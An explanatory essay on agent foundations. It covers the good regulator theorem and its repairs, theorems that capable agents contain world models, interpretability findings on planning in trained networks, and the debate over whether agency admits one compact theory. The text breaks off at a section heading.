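Suppose a river is low half the time and high half the time, and a lock-keeper controls a sluice. The canal stays at its normal level if he shuts the sluice when the river is low and opens it when the river is high. If he always does this, the entropy of the canal's level is zero. If he forgets to open the sluice on half of the high days, the canal is normal three-quarters of the time and floods the rest, so the entropy is about 0.81 bits.

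The proof generalises this example:

1. Suppose that the best possible regulator sometimes gets one outcome and sometimes another from the same state of the system.
2. It could then choose the outcome that is more common overall a little more often. If they are equally common, either will do.
3. This makes the outcomes more uneven and so lowers the entropy, which means that the regulator was not the best possible.
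4. The best regulator therefore gets only one outcome from each state. If several actions would produce that outcome, choosing among them at random is pointless, and the simplest regulator always takes the same one.

For the simplest of the best regulators, the regulator's action is a function of the system's state, $r = h(s)$. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because $h$ maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

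This is much weaker than their title, since the function may give the same action for every state. If the canal had a weir that kept it at its normal level whenever the sluice was shut, a board nailed across the sluice would be a perfect regulator, and by this definition also a model of the river. The proof also assumes that the regulator's action can depend directly on the system's state, so the regulator never has to infer the state. Low entropy means only that the outcome is predictable, so flooding the town every day would count as successful regulation. Conant and Ashby point out that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex.

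In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth wrote that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". His first, modest repairs replaced low entropy with high expected utility as the goal and let the regulator see only imperfect evidence about the system. The simplest of the best regulators then behaves as if it calculated the probability of each state and chose its action from those probabilities alone, but this doesn't mean that it actually calculates them. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this kind of result to cases where the outcome depends partly on chance as well as on the state and the action.

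Wentworth's main result is about what a regulator has to store. A harbour pilot, for example, takes soundings in the morning in a channel that may have silted up. In the afternoon he learns which ship is waiting and decides whether to bring it in. An old barge may be worth risking if the channel is 60 per cent likely to be deep enough, but an oil tanker only at 99.9 per cent. If every ship were a barge, he would need to remember only whether the probability was above 60 per cent. If any sort of ship may come, he has to remember the probability itself, because for any two probabilities, such as 70 and 80 per cent, there is some ship he should bring in at the higher but not the lower. If remembering things takes effort, he should forget everything else about the morning.

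The theorem has the same four conditions. The regulator makes the best possible decisions, it receives information in at least two stages, it stores as little of the earlier information as it can, and the later information can present enough different problems that every difference in the probabilities of the system's states matters. What the regulator stores must then be equivalent to the probability of each state given the earlier information.

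Unlike the original, this result is about the inside of a system. But few real systems make perfect decisions, and even fewer store only the minimum information. The theorem also doesn't show that the system has the other parts of an agent. The pilot could read the required probability for each ship off a printed card, without imagining what would happen if he ran one aground.

### The beliefs of a doorstop

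Another way to repair the theorem is to change what it means to have a model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) ask when an observer can consistently describe a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings.

A thermostat switches a heater on when the room cools to 19 degrees and off when it warms to 21. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off, so it goes from 19 to 20 to 21 and back again. The room is at 19 or 20 degrees whenever the thermostat is in its "on" state, and at 20 or 21 whenever it is in its "off" state. We can treat these possible temperatures as the content of the thermostat's beliefs in each state.

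The thermostat's beliefs even change in the right way. Suppose it is on and "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. After another minute of heating, the room should be at 20 or 21. If the thermostat doesn't detect 21, the room must be at 20, which agrees with the belief it has while on. If it does detect 21, it switches off, and its new belief is also true. In the first case it has lost information, because the evidence showed that the room was at exactly 20 and it still "believes" 19 or 20, but Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to become vaguer.

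In a system without randomness that changes in discrete steps, a regulator can keep itself and its surroundings within a chosen set of good states, given a suitable start, exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change consistently with the evidence and always imply that its goal is met. This theorem applies both to a thermostat and to an animal that regulates its own temperature.

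It also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore only one belief, roughly that the door is open and will stay open. That belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model is trivial, and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as she finds clues and rules out suspects. They don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, and they stress that the observer chooses the boundary, the goal and the interpretation.

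In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) argues that the good regulator theorem and a related principle from control theory define "internal model" so loosely that neither is evidence that agents need one. That seems right if the question is about agent structure. Successful regulation guarantees that we can describe a system as having beliefs, but the same is true of a doorstop. To show that a system has more substantial structure, a theorem must assume that it does more than keep one variable in place.

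### What a system must know to adapt

A stronger requirement is that the system cope with changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its surroundings, which is a model of what would happen if somebody intervened in them.

They work out the model from the changes that make the agent switch from one decision to another. Suppose a farmer has to decide whether to cover her hay, and covering it on a dry day costs her as much as leaving it out on a wet one. She should cover it if rain is more likely than not. We tell her that somebody has either seeded the clouds, with probability $q$, or prevented rain altogether. If seeding causes rain with probability $p$, the chance of rain is $qp$. We ask what she would do for different values of $q$. If she starts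 to cover the hay when $q$ passes 0.625, then $0.625 \times p = 0.5$, so we can infer from her decisions alone that $p = 0.8$.

Richens and Everitt show that the answers to enough questions of this kind reveal the whole network of causes behind the agent's utility, including causes the agent never observes. If the agent always decides perfectly, the reconstruction is exact, except in a few finely balanced environments. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction's error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss weak causal links.

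This theorem is the closest thing so far to a proof that adaptive systems must contain part of an agent, but its assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with every mixture of a broad class of changes to every variable in its environment. The theorem also applies only to decisions that don't affect that environment, just as covering hay doesn't affect the weather. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove the second restriction, and that an agent able to handle fewer changes would still have some causal knowledge.

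The result also applies only to agents that learn what has changed and have to respond well at once, like a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. Ashby's homeostat adapts only after its current settings have failed, often several times, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A general theory of adaptivity would include both, but only the doctor needs a causal model.

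### Recovering a world from an agent's choices

The related paper *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. Every state can be reached from every other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of steps. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would.

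Imagine a robot and a door that sometimes sticks. We want to find out how likely the door is to open when the robot pushes it, and the robot can't tell us.

1. We give the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then push the door ten times, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most $r$ times. Or it can press a blue button and push the door ten times, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than $r$ times.
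2. We ask which button it would press for each value of $r$ from 0 to 10.
3. If the door opens 70 per cent of the time, there is a 35 per cent chance that it opens at most six times and a 62 per cent chance that it opens at most seven times. A perfect robot therefore presses blue when $r$ is 6 and red when $r$ is 7.
4. The door's true probability of opening must then lie between about 0.65 and 0.74, because the robot would have switched at another value of $r$ if it didn't.

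By repeating this for every state and action, we can reconstruct the probabilities that govern the whole environment. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{P}$ of a probability $P$ satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The bound is loosest when $P$ is 0.5, and for that value it gives the following limits on the error:

| Success compared with the best possible agent | Goals up to depth 101 | Goals up to depth 10,001 |
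|---|---|---|
| As often | 0.071 | 0.007 |
| At least half as often | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| At least a tenth as often | 0.22 | 0.022 |

An agent that is bad at very long goals therefore reveals more about its world than a perfect agent that can manage only shorter ones. An agent that needs only a tenth of the best possible chance of success can choose the worse button as long as that button's chance is at least a tenth of the better one's. But when a goal involves thousands of pushes, in nearly every case one button is almost certain to succeed and the other almost certain to fail, so even this agent can seldom choose the worse one.

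But it may know very little about rare events. If the door sticks once in a thousand pushes, the bound at depth 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the probability of sticking.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. An agent that only ever has to reach a goal on the next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. A robot that knows that pushing a door works better than pulling it can choose correctly without knowing whether pushing works 70 or 90 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer nothing about the transition probabilities from the choices of a perfect agent of this kind.

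They also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, they trained agents on sequences of random actions of various lengths. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee an accurate reconstruction. But the average error of the reconstruction still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the maximum goal depth that the agent could handle well on average.

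### Knowing a world without planning in it

From these results Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must have learned a model of the world. This is true in the sense that the agent's policy contains all the information needed to simulate the world. They add that they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan. Similarly, one could work out much of the Moon's motion from a printed tide table, but nothing in the table represents the Moon or calculates where it will be.

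*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe, and makes the gap between knowing and planning easier to see. An agent that chooses between the red and blue buttons by tossing a coin always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices reveal nothing, so Cifuentes requires agents to do better.

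He also simplified the goals. The robot can choose between a goal of opening the door several times in a row and a goal of finding it stuck once. If the door opens with probability $p$, and the robot prefers three openings in a row to one sticking but one sticking to four openings in a row, then $p^3 \ge 1-p \ge p^4$, so $p$ lies between about 0.68 and 0.72. With such goals, the error for a perfect agent shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log n)/n$, faster than in the original theorem.

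In the proof for environments that the agent can't fully observe, an agent that succeeds as often as possible makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random. It will eventually push the door often enough, since no goal has a deadline. It may achieve its goal without knowing that it has. So an agent can have what these theorems call a world model and still wander aimlessly. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly, or if the goals referred only to what it could observe.

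Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, deals more directly with what is inside the system. He asks what an agent must remember when it sees only part of its world, and assumes only that it performs well on average over a set of tests. Each test is a bet on what will happen after certain actions. Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance after one history and a 20 per cent chance after another. An agent that always bets on the likelier outcome wins 80 per cent of the time. An agent whose memory is in the same state after both histories has to bet the same way after both, so it wins only half of its bets on average, 37.5 per cent fewer than the first agent. Any agent that does better than this on the two bets must remember something that distinguishes the histories.

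Nayebi also points out that no such theorem can prove that an agent must remember distinctions its tasks never test. This matters for a theory of optimisation because many strong optimisers have narrow tasks. A chess program, for example, doesn't need any information about the weather.

None of these theorems derives an agent's values either. In the door experiment the goal comes from outside, and in the hay test we know what the farmer cares about before we start. The theorems therefore derive only one of an agent's three parts, the world model.

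### The agent structure problem

Altair wants a theorem that supplies all three. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he suggests that a process that optimises successfully in a wide range of worlds would have to model which world it is in and choose its actions accordingly. He asks how to prove this. Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and people in the field now call this question the agent structure problem.

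Without further assumptions, strong optimisers and adaptive systems need not have agents inside, because they could be lookup tables, like the giant one that plays chess. For any finite task, we can write a system's policy as a table with one entry for each history of inputs. If a planner and a table give the same action in every situation, no test of their behaviour can tell them apart, so a theorem that assumes only good behaviour cannot prove that the system plans. The world-model theorems also apply to the table, which shows how little structure they require.

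The list's weakness is its size. If a system receives one of ten possible inputs at each of 100 steps, a complete list needs an entry for each of 10¹⁰⁰ histories, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A planner, with a model of the task and a search procedure, might need only a few thousand lines of code. A limit on size therefore rules out the list but not the planner. The limit has to be small compared with the number of situations, though. With three steps, the list needs only 1,000 entries.

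In 2024 Altair sketched a conjecture that, among policies too short to be lists, the better a policy performs across many environments, the more agent structure it must have. He has not proved it, and a proof would need an agreed measure of agent structure, which does not exist.

A size limit alone won't be enough to guarantee an agent inside. Anyone lost in a hedge maze whose hedges all connect to the outer one can get out by keeping one hand on the hedge. This rule fits in a sentence and works in infinitely many mazes, but a robot could follow it with no map, no plan and no information about where the exit is. The rule can be short because all these mazes share a layout that makes a map unnecessary.

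To exclude tricks like this, the theorem must also require success in a more varied set of worlds, or a better kind of success, such as speed. A robot that keeps a hand on the hedge may go round most of the maze, so one that had to get out quickly would benefit from a map. A theorem that required speed might come closer to showing that agents must plan, but as Cifuentes warned, it might no longer guarantee that we could reconstruct the world from their choices.

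### Looking for the parts in trained networks

Neural networks are a good place to look for agent structure that has developed on its own, because they are far too small to list every chess position and nobody writes their planning procedures by hand.

In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, without its usual search. They chose puzzles with one clearly best line of play and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity. It was right 92 per cent of the time. The network also seemed to use this information. Replacing its activity at the square where that later move would land disturbed its choice of the current move far more than doing the same at most other squares.

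Their puzzles favoured positions in which looking ahead helps, and following one good line is a more limited ability than comparing several. Diogo Cruz continued the work in 2025 and reported that the same network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered alternative lines, but that how far it looked ahead depended heavily on the position. This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, though it could also use many rules of thumb that involve no planning.

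The evidence from Sokoban is stronger. In this puzzle a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned to play without anyone giving it a model of the game or a planning procedure. They did this in three stages:

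1. They used probes to look for concepts that a planner would need.
2. They followed how plans formed in the network's internal activity.
3. They altered those plans and checked that the player's behaviour changed as a result.

The last stage matters most, because a probe can find information that a network never uses. Bush and colleagues also found that the plans emerged during training at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computing time. The network's planning resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues later traced part of the mechanism in a network of the same type, and found connections that extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the target squares. Some of these connections encode how a move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game.

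This network therefore has a plan and at least part of a world model. But it is only one type of network in one game, where players who don't plan do badly. The target also never changes, so the study can't show whether the network represents its goal separately from how it pursues that goal.

A 2023 study by Ulisse Mini and colleagues bears more directly on values. It examined a network that guides a mouse through a maze to cheese. Eleven of the network's internal channels tracked where the cheese was, and changing them gave the researchers partial control over where the mouse went. To that extent, the network looks as if it has a goal that can be edited. But a diagram of an agent with one box for its values would describe the network badly, because its information about the goal was spread over several places and it pursued different goals in different contexts.

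Other networks perform well without a good model. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained one on taxi journeys in New York and reported in 2024 that it nearly always gave valid directions. But the street map implied by its answers made little sense and included roads that don't exist. When they closed 1 per cent of the streets, its success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent. This is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee a good model only in systems that are competent across a wide range of tasks, because the network often failed when the streets changed. But it shows that a system can be very successful at the task people give it without having that broader competence.

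### Whether stronger systems err more consistently

If systems are more likely to have agents inside as they become more capable, we might expect their mistakes to become more consistent, because a planner with the wrong goal would keep pursuing it. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein doubted this in 2023. He had asked a small group of people to judge the intelligence and coherence of various animals, people, machines and organisations, and those judged more intelligent were generally judged less coherent. He called this the hot mess theory.

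In January 2026 Sohl-Dickstein, Alexander Hägele and other colleagues tested the idea on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is bias. If it gives different answers each time, part of its error is variance. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

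They tried this on multiple-choice science questions, programming tasks and other tests, and in all of them the models' mistakes were more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning or acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more coherent than smaller ones, or less. They also trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Larger networks learned to aim for the right point faster than they learned to do so reliably, so their remaining errors became more incoherent.

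This is some evidence against the idea that greater capability automatically produces a single, steady goal. But incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, so its incoherence is 20 per cent. A larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, so its incoherence is 50 per cent, although its variance is half the small model's and its total error is 2 rather than 10. Someone who fears a powerful system with a bad goal should care about the amount of bias as well as its share of the error.

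It is also unclear how much the scatter in a system's wrong answers reveals about what is inside it. A good planner that sees slightly different evidence each time may make a different mistake each time. But a lookup table with one wrong entry makes the same mistake whenever that entry is used, so its errors are perfectly coherent even though it has no goal and never plans.

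## Whether the subject allows one compact theory

Researchers did not need a theory that also covers farmers and ant colonies to find a plan inside a network that plays Sokoban. Many people in agent foundations hope for such a theory, in which most of the subject would follow from a few definitions and laws. If one exists, the best object for the field to study is whatever that theory is about. Otherwise, there may be no best object, and researchers could use agents for some problems and optimisation or adaptivity for others.

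Some people expect a theory of agency to be as compact as the theory of computation. Others expect a compact theory only for ideal agents, or a deeper theory that would contain the present one. At least one writer thinks the question assumes too much. They argue largely from the history of science, so their arguments depend heavily on what each episode shows.

### Agency as another kind of computation

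Computation had no exact definition before the 1930s, and Altair hopes that agency is now in a similar position. He doubts that Archimedes could have worked out computability theory, even though the people around him were examples of general-purpose computers. Archimedes lacked the experiences that would have drawn his attention to computing machines, whereas people today have plenty of experience with agents.

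Altair also wrote that Alan Turing studied computation to build better computers, but commenters on the post corrected him. Turing was trying to answer the mathematician David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could determine, for every statement of logic, whether it has a proof. To show that none could, Turing had to define a mechanical procedure exactly. This makes the precedent less encouraging, because agent foundations has no question as exact as Hilbert's. Even the agent structure problem, which comes closest, hasn't been stated exactly yet.

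The best evidence that computation allows one compact theory is that very different definitions by Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel and Turing turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Definitions of agency have not converged like this, as the disagreement about the giant chess table shows.

An anonymous commenter objected that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that people managed to formalise. The commenter argued that we remember such successes and forget the other ideas, so comparing agency to computation assumes what Altair needs to show. Another commenter, aysja, replied by listing important ideas that came from thought rather than experiment, including Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. According to aysja, most experiments lead nowhere too. The anonymous commenter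 answered that such ideas succeeded only because scientists went on to test them. Altair accepts that he will have to test any theory he develops, but says that after more than three years he doesn't have one.

Aysja's list shows that thinking alone can produce compact theories, but it doesn't show which subjects have them. Even the theory of computation gets less tidy when it takes time into account. The kind of machine doesn't affect what can be computed, but it does affect how long the computation takes. To check whether a word of 1,000 letters reads the same backwards, a Turing machine with one tape has to move back and forth between the two ends, which takes about half a million steps. A machine with two tapes can copy the word and compare the copies in about 3,000 steps. Computer scientists have found some order in running times too, mainly by ignoring differences of this size, but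 several of their central questions have been open for decades. If agency is like computation, its theory may also get less tidy once we limit the agent's time.

### Ideal agents and bounded agents

The forum post *We are confused about agency* (2026) gives a probability of about 65 per cent that its title is an incorrect description of what we know. The title is a common phrase in agent foundations, and the author suspects that people use it partly to signal group membership. In the author's view, maximising expected utility works quite well as a theory of ideal agents, and economics, statistics, game theory and learning theory already explain much of the rest. The author thinks one person could combine these fields, which share powerful concepts such as probability, into a picture that explains agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain biology, or perhaps a little worse.

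But *We are confused about agency* does not expect an elegant theory of bounded agents, whose time, memory and information are limited. Some general principles would apply to all of them, but different aspects of their behaviour might need different models, just as all organisms obey the laws of thermodynamics but use a great variety of mechanisms. The same author's series *Meta-theory of rationality* asks how elegant we should expect algorithms for intelligence to be. The author guesses, based on theoretical computer science, that no elegant theory of bounded rationality will be complete.

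The history of the subject fits this guess. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon called for a theory of rational behaviour that organisms could manage with the information and computing power they have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality, the term now covers a wide range of accounts from economics, psychology, biology, computer science and other fields. But seventy years without a single theory is only weak evidence that there isn't one, since people had studied plants and animals for far longer before Darwin gave biology a unifying theory.

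Cognitive scientists at least have a common method for getting from ideal agents to bounded ones. A psychologist might first work out how a farmer with a perfect memory would forecast storms. If real farmers give too much weight to recent years, the psychologist adds a limit on memory, works out the best forecasts possible with that limit, and compares them with the farmers' again. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that it makes sense to start with the more rational models because they are easier to falsify. But the psychologist learns about each new limit by observing people, so the method could produce a different model for every kind of agent.

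### The present theory as a limiting case

Richard Ngo, who also works on the theory of agency, objected in a comment on the post that flaws in expected utility theory are clues to a much better theory. He compared defenders of the current theory to pre-Einstein physicists, who could have pointed out that their equations already used space and time to make accurate predictions. Ngo expects the new theory to be broad. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as scale-free, so that evidence about economies and societies can also help AI alignment researchers.

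The author replied that Einstein began with the specific problem that observers moving at different speeds all measure the same speed of light. Someone in the thread pointed out that Einstein's thought experiments about synchronising clocks look a lot like philosophy. Einstein's example seems to support both ways of working, since he solved a specific problem by changing the concept of simultaneity.

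The same reply argued that flaws in a theory usually do mean that there is a better one, which contains the old theory as a limiting case. Relativity has a rule for combining a speed $u$ with a speed $v$, where $c$ is the speed of light:

$$w = \frac{u+v}{1 + uv/c^2}$$

For the passenger walking forward through the train, the result is less than a ten-trillionth of a kilometre an hour below the sum of the two speeds, so the old rule of adding the speeds works on trains. But if a spaceship travels at half the speed of light and fires a probe forwards at half the speed of light relative to the ship, the probe moves at 0.8 times the speed of light, while the old rule gives the full speed of light. Similarly, a theory of agents with a limit $b$ on their resources should turn into the theory of ideal agents as $b$ grows.

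The author correctly answered that a clean theory of bounded agents would have this limit if it existed, but that this doesn't show that it exists. Nor would the limit be enough to choose between theories, because very different bounded agents can have the same limit. Suppose that the true chance of a storm is 40 per cent. The farmer with the ripe wheat should wait, since this is below four in nine. If she estimates the chance from the share of stormy years among the last five, she will harvest too early about 32 per cent of the time. If she instead has perfect records but rounds every probability to the nearest half, she will treat 40 per cent as 50 and harvest too early every time. A longer memory in the first case, or finer rounding in the second, would bring her closer to the ideal farmer, but she would make different mistakes along the way.

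There is already a one-line theory with the right limit. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined a bounded-optimal agent as the program that does best among all those that a given machine $M$ can run:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_M} EU(\pi)$$

If the machine has no limits, $\pi^*$ is an ideal agent. For an ordinary laptop, though, we can't tell from the formula whether the best program would plan, or would store its goals in one place. A compact definition of bounded agents is easy to find, but Ngo needs compact laws about the programs that the definition picks out. He acknowledged that his argument relies on there being a clean new theory to discover.

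### Thinking that keeps changing how it thinks

In the notes *An Advent of Thought* (2025), Kaarel argues that thinking has no fixed structure for a theory to describe. The main argument is in the note *general intelligence is not that definite*. People think partly in language, which they invented. They later invented writing, textbooks, p-values and peer review, which changed how they think about many other things. A student who is comfortable with linear algebra thinks in vectors, whereas a beginner translates each problem into something more familiar. A theory of how people invent new ways to think wouldn't avoid the problem, because people use much the same kind of thinking for that as for everything else.

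Kaarel agrees that humanity has a finite description. He is fairly sure that a 1,000-line Python program, running on a laptop with internet access, could start a process that would quickly take over the world. But he thinks describing a thing is much easier than understanding it. A cube is easy to describe, but few people would notice that its 24 rotations correspond exactly to the 24 ways of rearranging its four long diagonals. The gap is larger for something that keeps changing itself. Someone who knew the position and momentum of every atom when evolution began would still not understand what evolution would produce billions of years later.

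Kaarel argues that a system designed to keep a fixed structure and only fill in content will either get nowhere or develop new structures that its designers don't understand. For example, a program that goes through every string of symbols and checks whether it is a valid proof would get nowhere, because a 1,000-character proof written with 50 possible characters is one of about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings. Human mathematicians find such proofs because they have better concepts.

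For the same reason, Kaarel objects to calling minds "computable approximations" of ideal ones such as AIXI. He compares this to calling a theorem an approximate grand formula for mathematics. A practical file compressor uses a few good ideas about which patterns files tend to contain, and we learn little about these ideas by calling the compressor an approximation to perfect compression. He allows that the comparison with an ideal is sometimes appropriate. His answer to how thinking works would be that "one finds good components for thinking, and puts them to use".

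In a comment under Altair's post, Kaarel wrote that anyone who asks what a theory of agents will be like has already half-assumed a wrong answer. The field he calls thinking-studies already exists and includes Turing's work on computation, Noam Chomsky's on syntax, Blaise Pascal's on probability and Darwin's on evolution. He expects it to keep growing new branches and never end in a final theory. Ngo, who expects a much better paradigm, endorsed this description but would rather call the field something like the study of intelligent agency and would add game theory. They otherwise agree on what the field contains, so they differ mainly about how far one theory will unify its results.

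Kaarel makes a good case that nobody will write down everything a thinker may come to do. His case against general laws is weaker, because it rests mostly on examples and a strong intuition. He typically gives his claims a probability of at least 85 per cent, but worries that he might be wrong about all of them. He also admits that there seems to be some unity to being good at things, which is hard to explain if thinking is a collection of very diverse tricks.

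### A short algorithm that learns the rest

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, accepts that there may be endless concepts and methods to discover, but he thinks that a short, understandable learning algorithm can find all of them and that human genes build one into the brain. Such an algorithm has settings with no single right value. For example, if B and then C have followed A twice, whether the algorithm should predict C the next time A and B appear depends on how regular its surroundings are. Byrnes doesn't think this matters much, because a wide range of settings will work. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, became far better than any human player even though nobody found its ideal settings.

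Another commenter replied that nobody has written down the brain's learning algorithm. The commenter added that a chimpanzee could see all the evidence in the world and never come up with general relativity, because a learner has to be able to form a hypothesis before it can test it. Kaarel answered that adults do mathematics with much more than evolution gave them before birth.

Byrnes and Kaarel could both be right, since Byrnes is talking about the learner and Kaarel about what it becomes. Someone who understands how AlphaZero learns can predict that it will get better at Go and explain why, but can't say which openings it will prefer. Which kind of understanding we need depends on our purpose. Kaarel is mostly concerned with people who want to make AI permanently safe, who would need to know what a system will do after years of changing itself.

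Kaarel calls a project infinite if people always have more progress left to make than they have made so far. A reader pointed out that this depends on how we measure progress. Suppose there is an endless series of puzzles, each as novel as the one before. The first is worth half a point, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Anyone who solves the first ten has over 99.9 per cent of the points, although infinitely many puzzles remain. A theory could likewise leave out most of what there is to know about thinking and still cover most of what matters to us.

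*We are confused about agency* argues that agents invent theories, so a theory of agents keeps absorbing other subjects. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen agreed, citing Kaarel's notes, but he thinks minds have a core that a compact theory might cover. It consists of the parts that a mind converges on over time, that determine its ultimate effects and that it keeps when it changes itself. He expects to change a great deal, for example, but thinks he could decide once and for all never to torture anyone pointlessly. If minds have such a core, Kaarel's argument wouldn't prevent a theory of it. Whether they do is an open question, and Benson-Tilsen's confidence about his own future values is only weak evidence that they do.

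### Biology before and after Darwin

In *We are confused about agency*, Benson-Tilsen accepts the comparison with biology for the sake of argument but draws the opposite conclusion. Before Darwin, biologists also had an extensive literature, but they lacked the concept they needed most. Linnaeus had classified the known species, and a biologist of his time might have thought nothing fundamental was missing. Benson-Tilsen adds that biologists in 1900 were still confused about several fundamental things, since they did not know about the networks in which genes switch one another on and off.

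The author replied that the period was short, because Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who had a partly correct explanation of adaptation, was Darwin's contemporary. But Lamarck published his theory in 1809, the year Darwin was born, and Darwin published his own fifty years later. In between, a reader of Lamarck could have believed that biology had explained adaptation. The author does wonder whether the standard the post applies to agency would have led to the same mistake about Lamarck.

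This precedent shows that a large literature is poor evidence that a subject has the right concepts. It doesn't show that the study of agency is waiting for its Darwin, because plenty of subjects with large literatures never had one. It also shows that a compact theory can coexist with endless variety. Suppose a shepherd breeds only from sheep whose fleeces are on average $S$ = 1 kilogram heavier than the rest of the flock's, and that the heritability of fleece weight, $h^2$, is 0.4. The next generation's fleeces will be heavier by about

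$$R = h^2 S = 0.4 \text{ kilograms}$$

The same equation holds approximately for cows' milk and finches' beaks, whichever genes are involved. But it doesn't explain how a sheep grows wool, which biologists have to study separately.

### Laws that came before their explanation

When Bagiński compared agents to complex systems, his example was Kleiber's law. In 1932 Max Kleiber reported that an animal's energy use rises roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass. A 300-kilogram pony is 10,000 times as heavy as a 30-gram mouse, but uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived this from the way blood vessels branch. In outline:

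1. Capillaries, the smallest vessels, are the same size in all mammals, so energy use is proportional to their number, $N$.
2. When a vessel branches, the total cross-section stays the same. At every level of the network it is therefore proportional to $N$.
3. A vessel's length is proportional to the cube root of the number of capillaries it feeds, so the longest vessels have a length proportional to $N^{1/3}$.
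4. The volume of blood is then proportional to $N \times N^{1/3} = N^{4/3}$.
5. Blood makes up a fixed share of body mass $M$, so $M$ is proportional to $N^{4/3}$, and energy use to $M^{3/4}$.

Biologists still argue about this derivation, and about whether the exponent is really three-quarters. If the derivation holds up, it is a good example of a compact explanation of one feature of a very complicated system. But probably nobody would have looked for the explanation if Kleiber hadn't first measured the animals. This counts against Altair's view that experiments have little to contribute at present.

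Altair has also considered chaos theory as a precedent that falls somewhere between mathematics and observation. In a published conversation, Altair and Elizabeth discussed a project on how the field acquired a paradigm, which might be no more than a set of methods that people agree will solve problems. Some of the field's evidence came from calculation. In 1975 Mitchell Feigenbaum noticed with a pocket calculator that many different equations become chaotic in stages that shrink by the same factor, about 4.669, and mathematicians proved this later. Researchers could study simulated agents in the same way, without laboratory animals.

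If this is the right precedent, people should look for regularities in the behaviour of agents. Psychologists already have a few. Richard Herrnstein reported in 1961 that when pigeons could peck either of two keys for food, the share of pecks they gave each key roughly matched the share of rewards it produced. Researchers have since disagreed about whether maximising reward explains this. A law like this is more modest than the theory Altair wants, but it is a specific result that theorists could try to derive.

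### How this bears on the choice of object

Darwin's theory explains a great deal about living things, but it is about populations whose members vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Viruses evolve this way, though many biologists don't count them as alive, and mules don't, because they are almost always sterile. Similarly, the derivation of Kleiber's law is about branching networks rather than animals. Both cases support trying to understand agents through a theory of something else, but they don't show whether that should be optimisation, adaptivity or a concept nobody has thought of.

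If Byrnes is right about learning, adaptivity is the most promising choice, because one short theory might explain how a baby, a chess program and a composer all improve. It would probably tell us less about the composer than about the baby, because so much of what a composer does depends on what she has already learned. If *We are confused about agency* is right, the theory can remain about agents, because the theory of ideal agents is good enough and no other concept would make the theory of bounded agents elegant. Researchers could then choose a different object of study for each problem, such as trust between people and AI systems, and accept that the results might never fit together.

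If Ngo is right, it is risky to choose now what a theory of agency should be about. Before relativity, nobody could have proposed that physicists study spacetime, because the concept didn't exist, and the right concept for agency may not exist yet either. Kaarel would expect even a good choice to go out of date as people find better ways to think about thinking.

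## What each choice would explain, and what it would miss

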